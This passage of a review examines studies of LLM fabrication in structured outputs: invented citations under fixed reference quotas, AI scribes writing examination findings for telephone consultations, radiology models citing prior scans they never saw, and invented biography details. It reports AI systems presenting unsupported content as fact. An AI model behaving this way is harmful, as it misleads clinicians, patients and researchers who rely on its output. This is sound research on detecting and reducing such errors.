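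If so, the ranking of models is hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 citations, while the eight models outside the GPT-5 family each gave between about 6,800 and 9,000. It may have picked from the lists as often as the others but offered few references from memory. In that case, its rate of 11.4% would be due in large part to the supplied lists.

### Five ways to ask the same question

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, varied the request more systematically. They wrote 144 prompts, 24 in each of six areas from medicine to the humanities, many of them asking what evidence supports a claim. Each of four models had to answer with a short text and a reference list with fixed fields, without searching the web. The researchers put every question in five ways:

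- The basic request asks for one paragraph and exactly five references.
- The date-window request also restricts the years of publication. Every window ends in 2025, and the median length is five years.
- The non-disclosure request tells the model not to claim access to memorized training documents.
- The survey request asks for a summary of related work, grouped into three or four approaches, with eight references.
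- The combined request applies all three constraints and asks for eight references.

This produced 2,880 answers with 17,443 references. For each reference, a program searched two databases and scored the candidates it found:

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v$$

Here *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap in authors' surnames, *y* the agreement in year and *v* the similarity of the venues. The program labelled a reference "existing" if its best score was at least 0.85, "fabricated" if its best score was below 0.60 or there was no candidate, and "unresolved" otherwise. Each cell below gives the percentage existing, then the percentage fabricated.

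| Model | Basic (5) | Non-disclosure (5) | Date window (5) | Survey (8) | Combined (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 / 15.7 | 34.9 / 16.5 | 11.9 / 34.7 | 47.5 / 16.1 | 10.6 / 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 / 28.1 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 0.5 / 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 / 36.9 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 0.8 / 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 / 44.2 | 7.8 / 41.0 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

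The date window did more than any other single constraint to lower the share of references that existed. That share fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. Both models still gave an average of five references per answer, and no more than 2.6% of any model's references had a year outside the window. A program that checked only the number of references and their dates would have passed nearly all of them, even though most could not be found.

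Like Naser's comparison, this one keeps the number of slots constant and changes which papers may fill them. Both studies found a large effect, though they used different models, questions and matching rules.

### Why eight references can be better than five

The survey request asked for three more references than the basic one, and the share of Claude Sonnet's references that existed rose from 38.1% to 47.5%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 2.8 to 16.2 points. The share that were fabricated barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that asking for more references always raises the rate of fabrication.

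Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude knew enough real references to use. The two requests also call for different papers. A survey of approaches can cite the well-known work in a field, while answering a question about the evidence for one claim may require a paper on exactly that point. A model could easily know eight papers suitable for the survey but only two that address the claim.

For Qwen, by contrast, the share of references that exist fell from 9.0% to 2.0%, and the fabricated share rose from 44.2% to 54.7%. The average number of existing references per answer also fell, from about 0.4 to 0.1, although the list was longer. If the longer list had been the only problem, Qwen could have given the same real references as before and invented the rest. The survey request seems to have made it worse at recalling papers too.

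Claude fabricated a smaller percentage of the references in its surveys than in its answers to the basic request, but more references per answer. The average answer to the basic request had 1.9 existing references and 0.8 fabricated ones, while the average survey had 3.8 and 1.3. A researcher who asked for the survey would get twice as many real papers on average, but would also have more fabricated ones to remove.

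These results don't isolate the effect of the quota, because the survey request changed both the number of references and the genre. Zhao, Tang and Qian had a sensible reason to request eight references for the survey, since five would have left fewer than two for each group of approaches. A request for eight references in the basic format would have separated the effect of the number from that of the genre. Each request also had only one wording.

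The non-disclosure instruction had little effect, and the changes for Claude and Qwen could be due to chance. It did lead models to omit the DOI or write "n/a" more often. The program used the DOI to find papers, so the missing DOIs may explain part of the small drop in references it confirmed to exist.

With all the constraints combined, GPT-4o still gave 7.4 references per answer. Across all 144 answers, only about five of its references matched a real paper.

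The "fabricated" figures in the table are too low because some of the references that the program left unresolved were also fabricated. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 references by hand, including 35 unresolved ones. Of those 35, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained unclear. Applying these proportions to the unresolved references in Claude's answers to the basic request raises its fabricated share from 16% to about 37%. The same adjustment does not reverse any of the differences between requests, so those comparisons are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

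### Lists of ten, twenty and thirty

Xu and colleagues provide a better test of the effect of list length, because they varied the number of references without changing the genre. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science. Of the 331,809 references they could extract, 50.3% were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. They found no consistent relationship between the length of a list and the share of its references that were invalid.

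The lack of a pattern is slightly surprising, and it suggests that models mix real and invented references from the start. If a model first listed the papers it could recall best and invented references only when those ran out, lists of thirty should have been worse than lists of ten.

Xu and colleagues infer that the errors come from the models' limited knowledge of the literature, not from the quantity of output. That may be right for the lengths they tested, but their shortest list had ten entries, and each of their areas has thousands of papers. Their result is weak evidence about what happens when a user wants five references on a narrow point that only two papers address. Barali and Paudel tested something closer to that situation. They used documents in which they knew the requested items were missing or too few, and enforcing a minimum had a large effect.

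The prompt may also have raised all the rates. It asks for "realistic and credible references", which a model could take as a request for references that merely look real. It also gives an example paper from the area. Grok 4 Fast had an invalid rate of 100% in artificial intelligence. The researchers found that it had assembled most of its references from parts of the examples in the prompt.

In their results, the share of invalid references rises from 27.6% among those dated 2000 to 98.8% among those dated 2025. But the models chose the dates themselves, so the pattern could arise partly because invented references tend to carry recent years. The experiments by Naser and by Zhao, Tang and Qian are better evidence that asking for recent papers increases fabrication, since the researchers set the publication period.

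### Nobody accepted a shorter list

The researchers in these three experiments never told the models that they could give fewer references than requested. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number and forbade explanations and apologies. Zhao, Tang and Qian also requested an exact number, though they scored whatever the models returned. Naser told the model to list at least eight papers but to cite only those it was sure of, so a model that was sure of only five could not follow both instructions.

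Models sometimes give fewer references than requested, even when they haven't been told they may. Qwen gave an average of 7.3 references when the survey request asked for eight. But only 2% of those references matched a real paper, so Qwen was far from giving only the references it knew.

No one has yet compared a prompt asking for exactly eight references with one that asks the same question but requests up to eight, with fewer if the model knows fewer. Usman made a similar comparison for GPT-5.5 using a form with escape values, and the model's fabrication rate changed completely. Without an equivalent test for references, we can't say how much of the fabrication comes from the quota.

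### Models that can search

Most of the results so far come from models answering without web search, but many assistants now search the web. Xu and colleagues also ran their requests with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average rate of invalid references rose from 52.7% to 54.8%, and GPT-5's rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. This is weak evidence that search doesn't help, because they used a third-party service and warn that its settings may not activate the developers' own search tools.

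*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web links that these systems cite. The paper counted a link as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, had no copy of it. The archive lacks some real pages, so a few of the links counted as hallucinated may once have worked.

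Ten systems answered 100 research questions, and the share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate and gave about 113 links per question. With ordinary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 4.8%. OpenAI's deep research system gave about 41 links per question, and only 3.5% were hallucinated, a lower rate than for any of OpenAI's four ordinary search models in the study.

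Rao and colleagues conclude that more citations are not more reliable and, if anything, are less so. Their data support the first claim, but the second is based on comparing different systems that chose their own number of links, and OpenAI's deep research system doesn't fit the pattern. They suggest that this system may cite only pages it has visited, though they could not inspect it to check.

Even with search, models also make many errors in references to real papers. In the BibTeX study, the models searched for 97.4% of the entries. They got 92.7% of the fields right for highly cited papers but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page numbers fared worst, with accuracy falling from 93.2% to 41.4%. On recent papers, Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4% of the fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

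Rao and Callison-Burch think that models often find the right paper and then write its details from memory instead of copying them from the page. That would explain why a paper's fame still matters when search is available. Rao and Callison-Burch could not confirm this because the developers' software doesn't show where each detail came from.

The studies show that a search tool does not remove the problem by itself, although the models tested are no longer the newest and current ones may well search better.

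### Checking references after the model writes them

A reference is unusually easy to check, and checking works well. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link loads and, if not, whether the archive has a copy. The models could call it and then correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Another breakdown of GPT-5.1's final links classes 1.8% as hallucinated, which is hard to square with 0.6% dead.)

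The program could not classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. It also cannot check whether a working page supports the claim. The program helps only if the model uses its results, and in a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, through as many as 14 rounds of correction.

A database is more reliable than a model for the details of a paper. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up each paper's record and asked the model to revise its BibTeX entry to match. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision made errors in only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude ran the lookup themselves while also searching the web, they made errors in 4.8% of those fields.

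Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. That is probably part of the reason, but the separate version also had an advantage. Its software looked up the paper with the web address or DOI already in the benchmark's records, while in the other version the model had to find the paper. A user who knows only a title would not have that address or DOI.

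Asking another model whether a reference is accurate is much less reliable. Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 100 references, half of them valid. The average score was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best model scored 56% by rejecting nearly every reference.

Asking the same question again works better, because invented references tend to change. In Naser's data, 88.9% of the citations that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real paper, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. When three or more models gave the same citation, 95.6% matched. If the data include picks from supplied lists, these figures overstate how well the check works, since a model could easily pick the same real paper from a list again. Xu and colleagues used no such lists and found the same tendency in all 13 models. Repetition helps decide which references to check first,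 though well-known papers will pass this test more easily than obscure ones.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Audits of published papers show how many fabricated references get past their authors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. Some real references always fail to match a database, so the researchers counted as fabricated only the failures above the rate from before language models became widespread.

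By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. The researchers estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references entered these four collections in 2025. Most affected papers had a few bad references among many good ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking each one.

The Lancet study mentioned earlier found a far lower rate, but it counted fabricated citations across a whole collection, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate an excess at the end of a steep rise.

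Xu and colleagues used software to flag 2,530 suspicious references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking them by hand and confirmed that 739, in 604 papers, were invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025.

People make such errors too. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper in 16 of the papers and traced it to the "cite" button on a website that hosts conference submissions. This is one reason to compare rates over time instead of blaming every bad reference on a model.

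Review catches few hallucinated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. They also estimate that 78.8% of hallucinated references in arXiv submissions get past the site's moderators.

The rise probably comes from language models. It followed their spread and was larger in fields where the wording of abstracts suggests heavier use of them (a correlation of 0.44). But the audits measure how common fabricated references are and don't record what authors typed. A published paper could look the same whether its author demanded ten references or asked for a draft introduction and received references without requesting any.

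## Expected sections in clinical notes and radiology reports

A model asked to draft a paper's introduction may include references that nobody requested, because introductions usually have them. Clinical documents have expected parts too. A discharge summary, which a hospital writes when a patient goes home, normally includes a follow-up plan. A radiology report often compares the new image with an earlier one. A model may write these parts without being asked, because it has usually seen many examples in which they were filled in.

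Experimenters can't remove this kind of slot as easily as they can delete a line from a schema, so radiology researchers instead changed the reports they trained their models on.

### Follow-up plans that nobody made

Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, sampled 100 adult emergency department visits at the University of California, San Francisco, excluding patients who were admitted to the hospital. They gave GPT-4 the clinician's note on each visit and asked for a discharge summary, with the instruction "Do not include any additional information not present in the note."

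Two residents in emergency medicine checked each summary against its note. They classed an error as a hallucination if the note did not contain the correct value and as an inaccuracy if it did, so the errors they classed as hallucinations correspond closely to fabrications. GPT-4 fabricated something in 42% of the summaries and left out relevant information in 47%, but only 10% contained an inaccuracy. The older GPT-3.5 fabricated something in 64%. The table sorts GPT-4's fabrications by type, based on the reviewers' comments.

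| Fabricated content | Count |
|---|---|
| Words that the hospital had redacted from the note | 15 |
| Follow-up with outpatient specialists | 11 |
| Return precautions (symptoms that should bring the patient back) | 7 |
| Plan for medication | 3 |
| Follow-up with the patient's primary care doctor | 3 |
| Other follow-up instructions | 3 |
| Treatment in the emergency department | 3 |
| A diagnosis, a cause or a symptom | 3 |

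Of these 48 fabrications, 27 concern what should happen after the patient leaves. One summary listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, though the note mentioned neither. Williams and colleagues observe that the invented instructions often suited the patient, as if they came from a standard set for that diagnosis. This is consistent with GPT-4 filling in the follow-up instructions with what discharge summaries usually contain.

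For the physical examination, by contrast, the notes contained plenty of findings. GPT-4's typical error in that section was to omit findings, which it did in 20% of the summaries. The reviewers' comments include only one invented finding, a tender carotid artery. If GPT-4 had a general habit of embellishing, it would probably have invented more.

Genre expectations explain the errors around redactions less clearly. Before the study, the hospital removed identifying details from the notes, and the process also removed some clinical words. GPT-4 filled one of the gaps with "headache". It could have done so because a summary without a diagnosis looked incomplete, or simply because the sentence was missing a word. The worst error occurred where the diagnosis itself had been redacted. GPT-4 wrote that a patient with a migraine had vertigo, probably from a stroke. An emergency physician rated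 the potential harm of that error at 6 out of 7, compared with an average of 0.42 for fabrications.

Hospitals that use models on their own unredacted notes would not have these gaps. When Williams and colleagues disregarded the redactions, along with the invented follow-up instructions and return precautions, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

The study has no free-form comparison, such as a request to describe the visit in a paragraph, so it shows where the fabrications occurred but not whether the genre increased their number. It also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the 42% is weak evidence about current models.

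### Comparisons with scans that the model never saw

Radiologists usually compare a chest X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and describe findings as "unchanged" or "improved". Using a keyword search, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar found such language in 76.3% of the reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays (*Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, 2022). This figure is slightly too high because "change" can also describe a disease, as in "emphysematous change". Developers trained early report-writing models on reports paired with only the current images. The models then described a heart or lung as "stable" when they had no earlier image to compare it with.

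This follows from the way such models learn. Training raises the probability of the words in the radiologist's report, given the image that the model receives. Let *c* be a comparison in the report, *x* the current image, and *e* the existence of an earlier image. Then the probability that the model should learn is

$$P(c \mid x) = P(c \mid x, e)\,P(e \mid x) + P(c \mid x, \text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e \mid x)$$

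Suppose 80% of patients have an earlier image, and radiologists mention it in 90% of those cases and never otherwise. Unless the current image hints at whether an earlier one exists, the model that best fits the reports will write a comparison 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), even for patients on their first visit. It learns how often radiologists make comparisons but can't learn when they do, because its input never included the earlier image.

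Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, tested this by changing the training text. Their model, RadTex, referred to earlier studies in 43.0% of its reports. When they deleted sentences containing such references from the training reports and retrained the model, the references fell by 99.8%. The task was the same both times, so the change must have come from the training text.

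The cleaning lowered a score for the reports' clinical accuracy by 4.0%, perhaps because many of the deleted sentences also described the current image. For example, one radiologist's report in MIMIC-CXR mentions signs of pneumonia in a sentence that begins "Compared to the prior radiograph", so deleting that sentence also removes the mention of pneumonia.

The 99.8% figure also overstates how complete the result was. Quigley and colleagues used the same filter, which searched for "prior" and "compar", to clean the training reports and to count the references afterwards. A sample report from the model trained on the cleaned reports still contains the phrase "stable in appearance" about part of the chest, an implied comparison that the filter would miss.

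Training on partly cleaned reports may not help. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, had GPT-4 edit about 20,000 training reports, but GPT-4 removed only around 60% of the references to prior exams. Further training on the edited reports did not reduce hallucinated references. Preference training, which taught the model to prefer the edited reports to the originals, cut the share of reports with a reference by about half. The variant with the lowest share also seemed to make major errors more often. In an expert review of 33 cases, 85% of its reports had a major error, compared with 64% before this training.

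Banerjee and colleagues also point out that these phrases can hide information. For example, a reader can't tell from "cardiac size is unchanged" whether the heart is enlarged.

### Supplying the missing scans

Deleting comparisons produces a model that can't make them even when an earlier scan exists. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (October 2025), Kang, Lee and colleagues instead gave the model the earlier scans. They trained one version of Google's MedGemma-4B on single images and another with the available context, which included earlier studies, additional views, the reason for the scan and the imaging technique. They then tested both versions without any context, so neither had an earlier scan to compare. The table shows the percentage of reports that referred to an earlier scan, alongside the older results.

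| Study | Change in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quigley and colleagues | References deleted | 43.0 | about 0.1 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Further training on partly cleaned reports | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Preference training | 51.6 | 20.9 to 27.4 |
| Kang and colleagues, detailed findings | Context supplied | 22.9 | 10.7 |
| Kang and colleagues, concluding impression | Context supplied | 43.8 | 25.8 |

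The studies used different lists of keywords, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Kang and colleagues' list includes "new", "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image, so some of the remaining references may be false alarms.

The model that had seen earlier scans in training made far fewer comparisons when it was given none. It seems to have learned part of radiologists' rule of comparing only when there is something to compare with. Its accuracy without context was higher than the other version's on five of the six evaluation sets and about one point lower on the sixth. The earlier scans may not account for all of the improvement, since the training added other context too. A quarter of the impressions still contained a comparison word, so the added context did not solve the problem.

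Training text can also affect how a model handles parts of a document that it has no information for. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, that they had fine-tuned on 9,250 synthetic consultations and their reference notes. Both models received the same prompt for a SOAP note. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 3.44 placeholders per note, such as "Allergies: Not documented", while the fine-tuned model wrote none. The fine-tuned model also replaced the prompt's headings with the reference notes' "S:", "O:", "A:" and "P:" in all 250 test notes.

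A model that writes no placeholders may leave an item out instead of inventing content. After revision, a checking model judged 98.4% of the small model's claims acceptable, compared with 99.2% for GPT-4.1. The small model had 13 critical hallucinations and GPT-4.1 had one, but differences in the models' abilities could easily explain that gap.

### Examinations that never took place

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then checks and signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on what scribes add to notes. The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial products, mostly in August 2026, and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actors, published doctor–patient encounters and scripts the researchers wrote. A model searched the notes for possible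 errors. Two models then tried to refute each important one against the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. After these checks, 618 findings remained, spread over 31.3% of the notes.

Some of the consultations were by telephone, so the clinician could not examine the patient. Two of the three scribes nevertheless reported examination findings. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't. The resulting note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. The table lists this and other cases where a scribe filled an expected part of the note without support.

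| Part of the note | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical examination, after a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | The rash on the telephone call |
| Vital signs | 13 | 4 | A temperature that the patient took at home appears as a clinical measurement, with the value 13.7°C |
| Patient's name and sex | 93 | 34 | An inaudible name becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
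| Investigations | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing that the patient still has to book appears as done |
| Counselling and negative history | 20 | 8 | The clinician asks whether another doctor explained the risks of aspirin, and the note says that the advice was given |

These figures count findings, and several findings can describe one error. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings correspond to about 265 distinct errors.

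The invented names are partly a product of the test, because none of the scribes had a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex. But 24.8% of notes still had a verified failure when invented identities and dates were excluded. A patient record would not have supplied the examination findings in the notes from telephone visits, because no examination had taken place.

For most of the findings in those examinations, the scribe had taken what the patient said and rewritten it as something the clinician observed. The rash may have been real, but the scribe fabricated the claim that a clinician saw it. A later reader would trust that claim more than a patient's description over the phone.

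The third product, Scribe A, had no findings of this type from the same set of consultations, so an expected examination section does not force a scribe to fill it. However, all 53 findings in which a note left out a diagnosis the clinician had stated, such as gastroenteritis, came from Scribe A. The products also differed in their input, since Scribe A received transcripts and the other two received audio. Fox and colleagues did not try the same product with and without an examination section, which would have tested the genre's effect directly.

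Two clinicians checked samples of the findings and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. Their samples also included 13 candidate errors that the models had rejected, but the clinicians judged all of these genuine too. Either the models were too strict, or clinicians tend to agree when shown a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't rule out the second explanation.

Clinicians who use scribes report similar additions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 100 participants in a 2024 trial at an Australian hospital service. Of the 43 who responded, 47% had noticed hallucinations, including weights, blood pressures, drug allergies, living arrangements and smoking habits that nobody had discussed. A clinic note usually has a place for each of these. The survey doesn't give a rate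 per note, but the problem may be uncommon in any one note, since a senior clinician who compared 18 scribe notes with their transcripts before the trial scored them 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) also collected physicians' reports of fabricated or misrepresented examination findings, diagnoses, symptoms and dates.

The radiology experiments suggest an explanation. A doctor examining a patient sees and feels things that the recording doesn't capture. One doctor in the Australian trial said, "I don't necessarily say everything." Notes paired with transcripts will therefore contain examination findings that are missing from the transcripts, much as the radiology reports contained comparisons that had no source in the image. A model trained on such pairs would learn to write findings that its transcript doesn't support. This is only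 a guess about the three commercial products, because Fox and colleagues did not examine how the scribes were trained.

It also means that an unsupported statement is not always false. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's own study, in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and in 20% of the notes that physicians wrote about the same encounters. Some of the "hallucinations" in the physicians' notes may have been accurate observations that the physicians never said aloud.

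### Interpretation or invention

When doctors write clinical notes, they are supposed to interpret the consultation. A doctor turns "it hurts after I eat" into "postprandial pain", and may record a likely diagnosis without having named it to the patient. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the April 2026 paper in which a more lenient judge cut the apparent hallucination rate by about three quarters, argues against treating all such additions as errors. It says that a strict standard misrepresents how good the notes are and, worse, that training models to meet it might remove medical reasoning that makes the notes useful. Fox and colleagues point out that the paper comes from a vendor's research team, which has an interest in a standard that flags fewer errors. The argument still deserves an answer, and the paper includes a full consultation and note that can be used to test it.

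The patient has had burning pain in the upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. They have taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, often without food, and their father had stomach trouble, possibly ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders a test for a bacterium "that can cause ulcers". The doctor never says the patient has an ulcer, but the note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" first in its assessment.

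The diagnosis is a reasonable inference. The symptoms, the ibuprofen and the doctor's own decisions all point to it, and a colleague reading the transcript would probably reach it too. But the note's wording is too confident, because the doctor was still waiting for tests. The paper's shorter version of the example puts "Likely" before the diagnosis, and the note omits it. With that word restored, the objection to the strict standard holds here.

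The same note begins its examination section with "Alert, in no acute distress". The doctor pressed on the patient's abdomen and described the result, but did not mention alertness or distress. The lenient judge accepted the phrase as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs, so the judge was also assuming what the examination found. The phrase is probably true, since the doctor was in the room and would have noticed a patient in distress.

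Medical reasoning can lead from symptoms to a diagnosis, but it can't establish that someone carried out an examination or what they saw. The paper's rules partly reflect this by requiring the judge to reject any procedure or test that nobody mentioned, but they exempt stock phrases, which are the kind of content a genre template supplies. The note also gives the patient's age as 54 and their smoking history as 15 "pack-years", the equivalent of a pack a day for 15 years. Neither number can be inferred from the transcript, in which the patient never gives an age and says only that they smoked for about fifteen years.

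Researchers disagree most about the follow-up plan. The note suggests referral to a gastroenterologist if the symptoms persist, but the doctor did not mention a referral. The lenient judge accepted this because guidelines recommend it. Williams and colleagues' reviewers would have counted it as invented follow-up. In their prompt, Fatehi and colleagues call unsupported advice of this kind "a fabrication, not a reasonable inference", yet they instruct their checking model to skip generic plan items such as "monitor symptoms", so their accuracy figures would miss some unsupported advice. The stricter view seems right for a plan because a later doctor may read the sentence as a decision that a colleague made and discussed with the patient.

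Rules like these can change a study's results more than the choice of scribe does. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidate errors that a reviewing model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, on the same notes and transcripts. ("Lenient" here means lenient towards the accusation, so it produces more errors, whereas the lenient judge in *Beyond Literal Summarization* produced fewer.)

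The findings about telephone examinations, however, do not depend on a harsh rule. Under the strict instruction, reviewers could dismiss a candidate error as a defensible inference or a convention of medical writing. They dismissed about nine in ten, but they kept the 42 findings about examinations. A scribe could have recorded the rash in the part of the note for what the patient reported, which would have avoided the error without losing any information.

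## Invented details in biographies and résumés

Readers expect biographies and résumés to include a person's dates, education, employers and achievements. When a model writes a biography from memory, an evaluator has no source document to check it against, so whether a detail is a fabrication depends on what the model learned in training. A résumé rewrite is more like a clinical note, which an evaluator can check against the transcript of the consultation. The candidate's old résumé is the only evidence, so a skill that isn't in it is unsupported, even if it would suit the candidate.

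### Checking a biography one fact at a time

The best-known measure of invention in biographies dates from 2023. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, for 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The prompt lists no details, so the model decides what a biography should contain. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. Other annotators then looked for each fact in the English Wikipedia. The score of a biography *y* is

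$$f(y) = \frac{\text{facts in } y \text{ that Wikipedia supports}}{\text{all facts in } y}$$

A system's FActScore is the average of these scores over the biographies it wrote, excluding requests it declined. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. It declined 14.2% of the requests, and counting those as zero would lower its score to 50.0%.

A system can greatly raise its score by leaving out details it would have to guess. Suppose it writes about a famous painter and gets nine of ten facts right. It also writes about a little-known botanist, for whom it has six reliable facts and would have to guess the birth date, university, spouse and prizes.

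| What it writes about the botanist | Supported facts | Botanist's score | Average with the painter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six known facts and four wrong guesses | 6 of 10 | 60% | 75% |
| The six known facts | 6 of 6 | 100% | 95% |
| Only that she was a botanist | 1 of 1 | 100% | 95% |
| A refusal | none | not counted | 90% |

The second biography deserves its higher score because it omits unknown details instead of inventing them. But the third scores just as well and is nearly useless. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures precision, not coverage. It also can't show whether a model detected that it lacked a detail and left it out, or simply wrote less.

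A claim missing from a reference source isn't always fabricated. Perplexity AI, which searches the web, wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities over the years, which his Wikipedia page does not mention. The claim would fit almost any celebrity, so the system may have produced it by following the conventions of celebrity biographies, but it could also have found it on another website.

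### People the model knows little about

ChatGPT's score for biographies fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least. The prompt was the same for everyone, so the biography template alone can't explain the drop. Requests for famous and recent papers showed a similar pattern. Web search did not solve the problem, since the score of Perplexity AI, which searches the web, also fell by half for people mentioned less often.

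Later models have the same weakness. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that reduces copyright risk by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one. As the researchers loosened this constraint, biographies of well-known people quickly became more accurate. Biographies of rare and very rare people levelled off at much lower precision because the large model, Llama 3.1 70B, is unreliable about them.

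*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, and finds that the models behave much as they do with rare real ones. If the same is true of people, invented names would make good test items for biographies. Any birthplace a model gave for an invented person would be a fabrication, so evaluators wouldn't need to research the lives of obscure real people to check the answer.

These results show where models make errors, but not whether the biography format causes them. A model that invents a birthplace in a biography might also invent one when asked directly where the person was born.

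*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a biography's form, because it varies which of three common sections a model has to write ("Early life", "Personal life" and "Career"). With "Early life" and "Personal life", precision was 82.49% when the model had to stay in one section and 85.35% when it could move on to the other. With "Early life" and "Career", the figures were 86.02% and 88.27%.

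The paper proposes that a model confined to one section runs out of learned facts and starts to guess. This would also help explain why Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of biographies. The effect is small, about one extra unsupported fact in every 35 to 45, but it suggests that having to keep filling a section leads to some invention.

### Naming the details or allowing a short answer

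A user can explicitly require the details that a genre usually includes. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for overviews of about 200 words that "must include key details such as" three named items. For the actor Robin Williams, these were occupation, place of birth and children. A program first checked whether each answer resembled a description of the right subject, then whether it gave the three details correctly. The table shows percentages for six of the models.

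| Model | Declined to answer | Wrong subject, among answers | Details wrong or missing, where the subject was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4 | 21.6 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5 | 10.1 | 8.2 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9 | 10.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 14.2 | 27.0 |

GPT-5 mini declined about half of the requests, while GPT-4.1 mini declined almost none, so a request for details doesn't make every model answer. Out of 100 requests, GPT-4.1 mini would describe the right subject in about 78 cases and the wrong one in 22, while GPT-5 mini would describe the right one in 46 and the wrong one in 4. GPT-5 mini's caution would therefore prevent 18 answers about the wrong subject, but also 32 that were at least about the right one.

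The program counts omitted details as errors, so the last column is not a fabrication rate. A biography that gave Williams's occupation and birthplace but marked any children as unknown would get the same score as one with an invented daughter. The subjects include businesses and paintings as well as people. Robertson and colleagues did not run the same request without the named details, so the results don't show whether naming them leads models to guess more.

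In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B for biographies of 682 people, and told it that a brief biography was fine and that it should not pad with guesses. Many biographies still contained false claims. The researchers wanted to guarantee that a chosen share of outputs would be free of false claims. The model could meet a target of about 40% unaided, but they had to filter its drafts to meet much higher targets.

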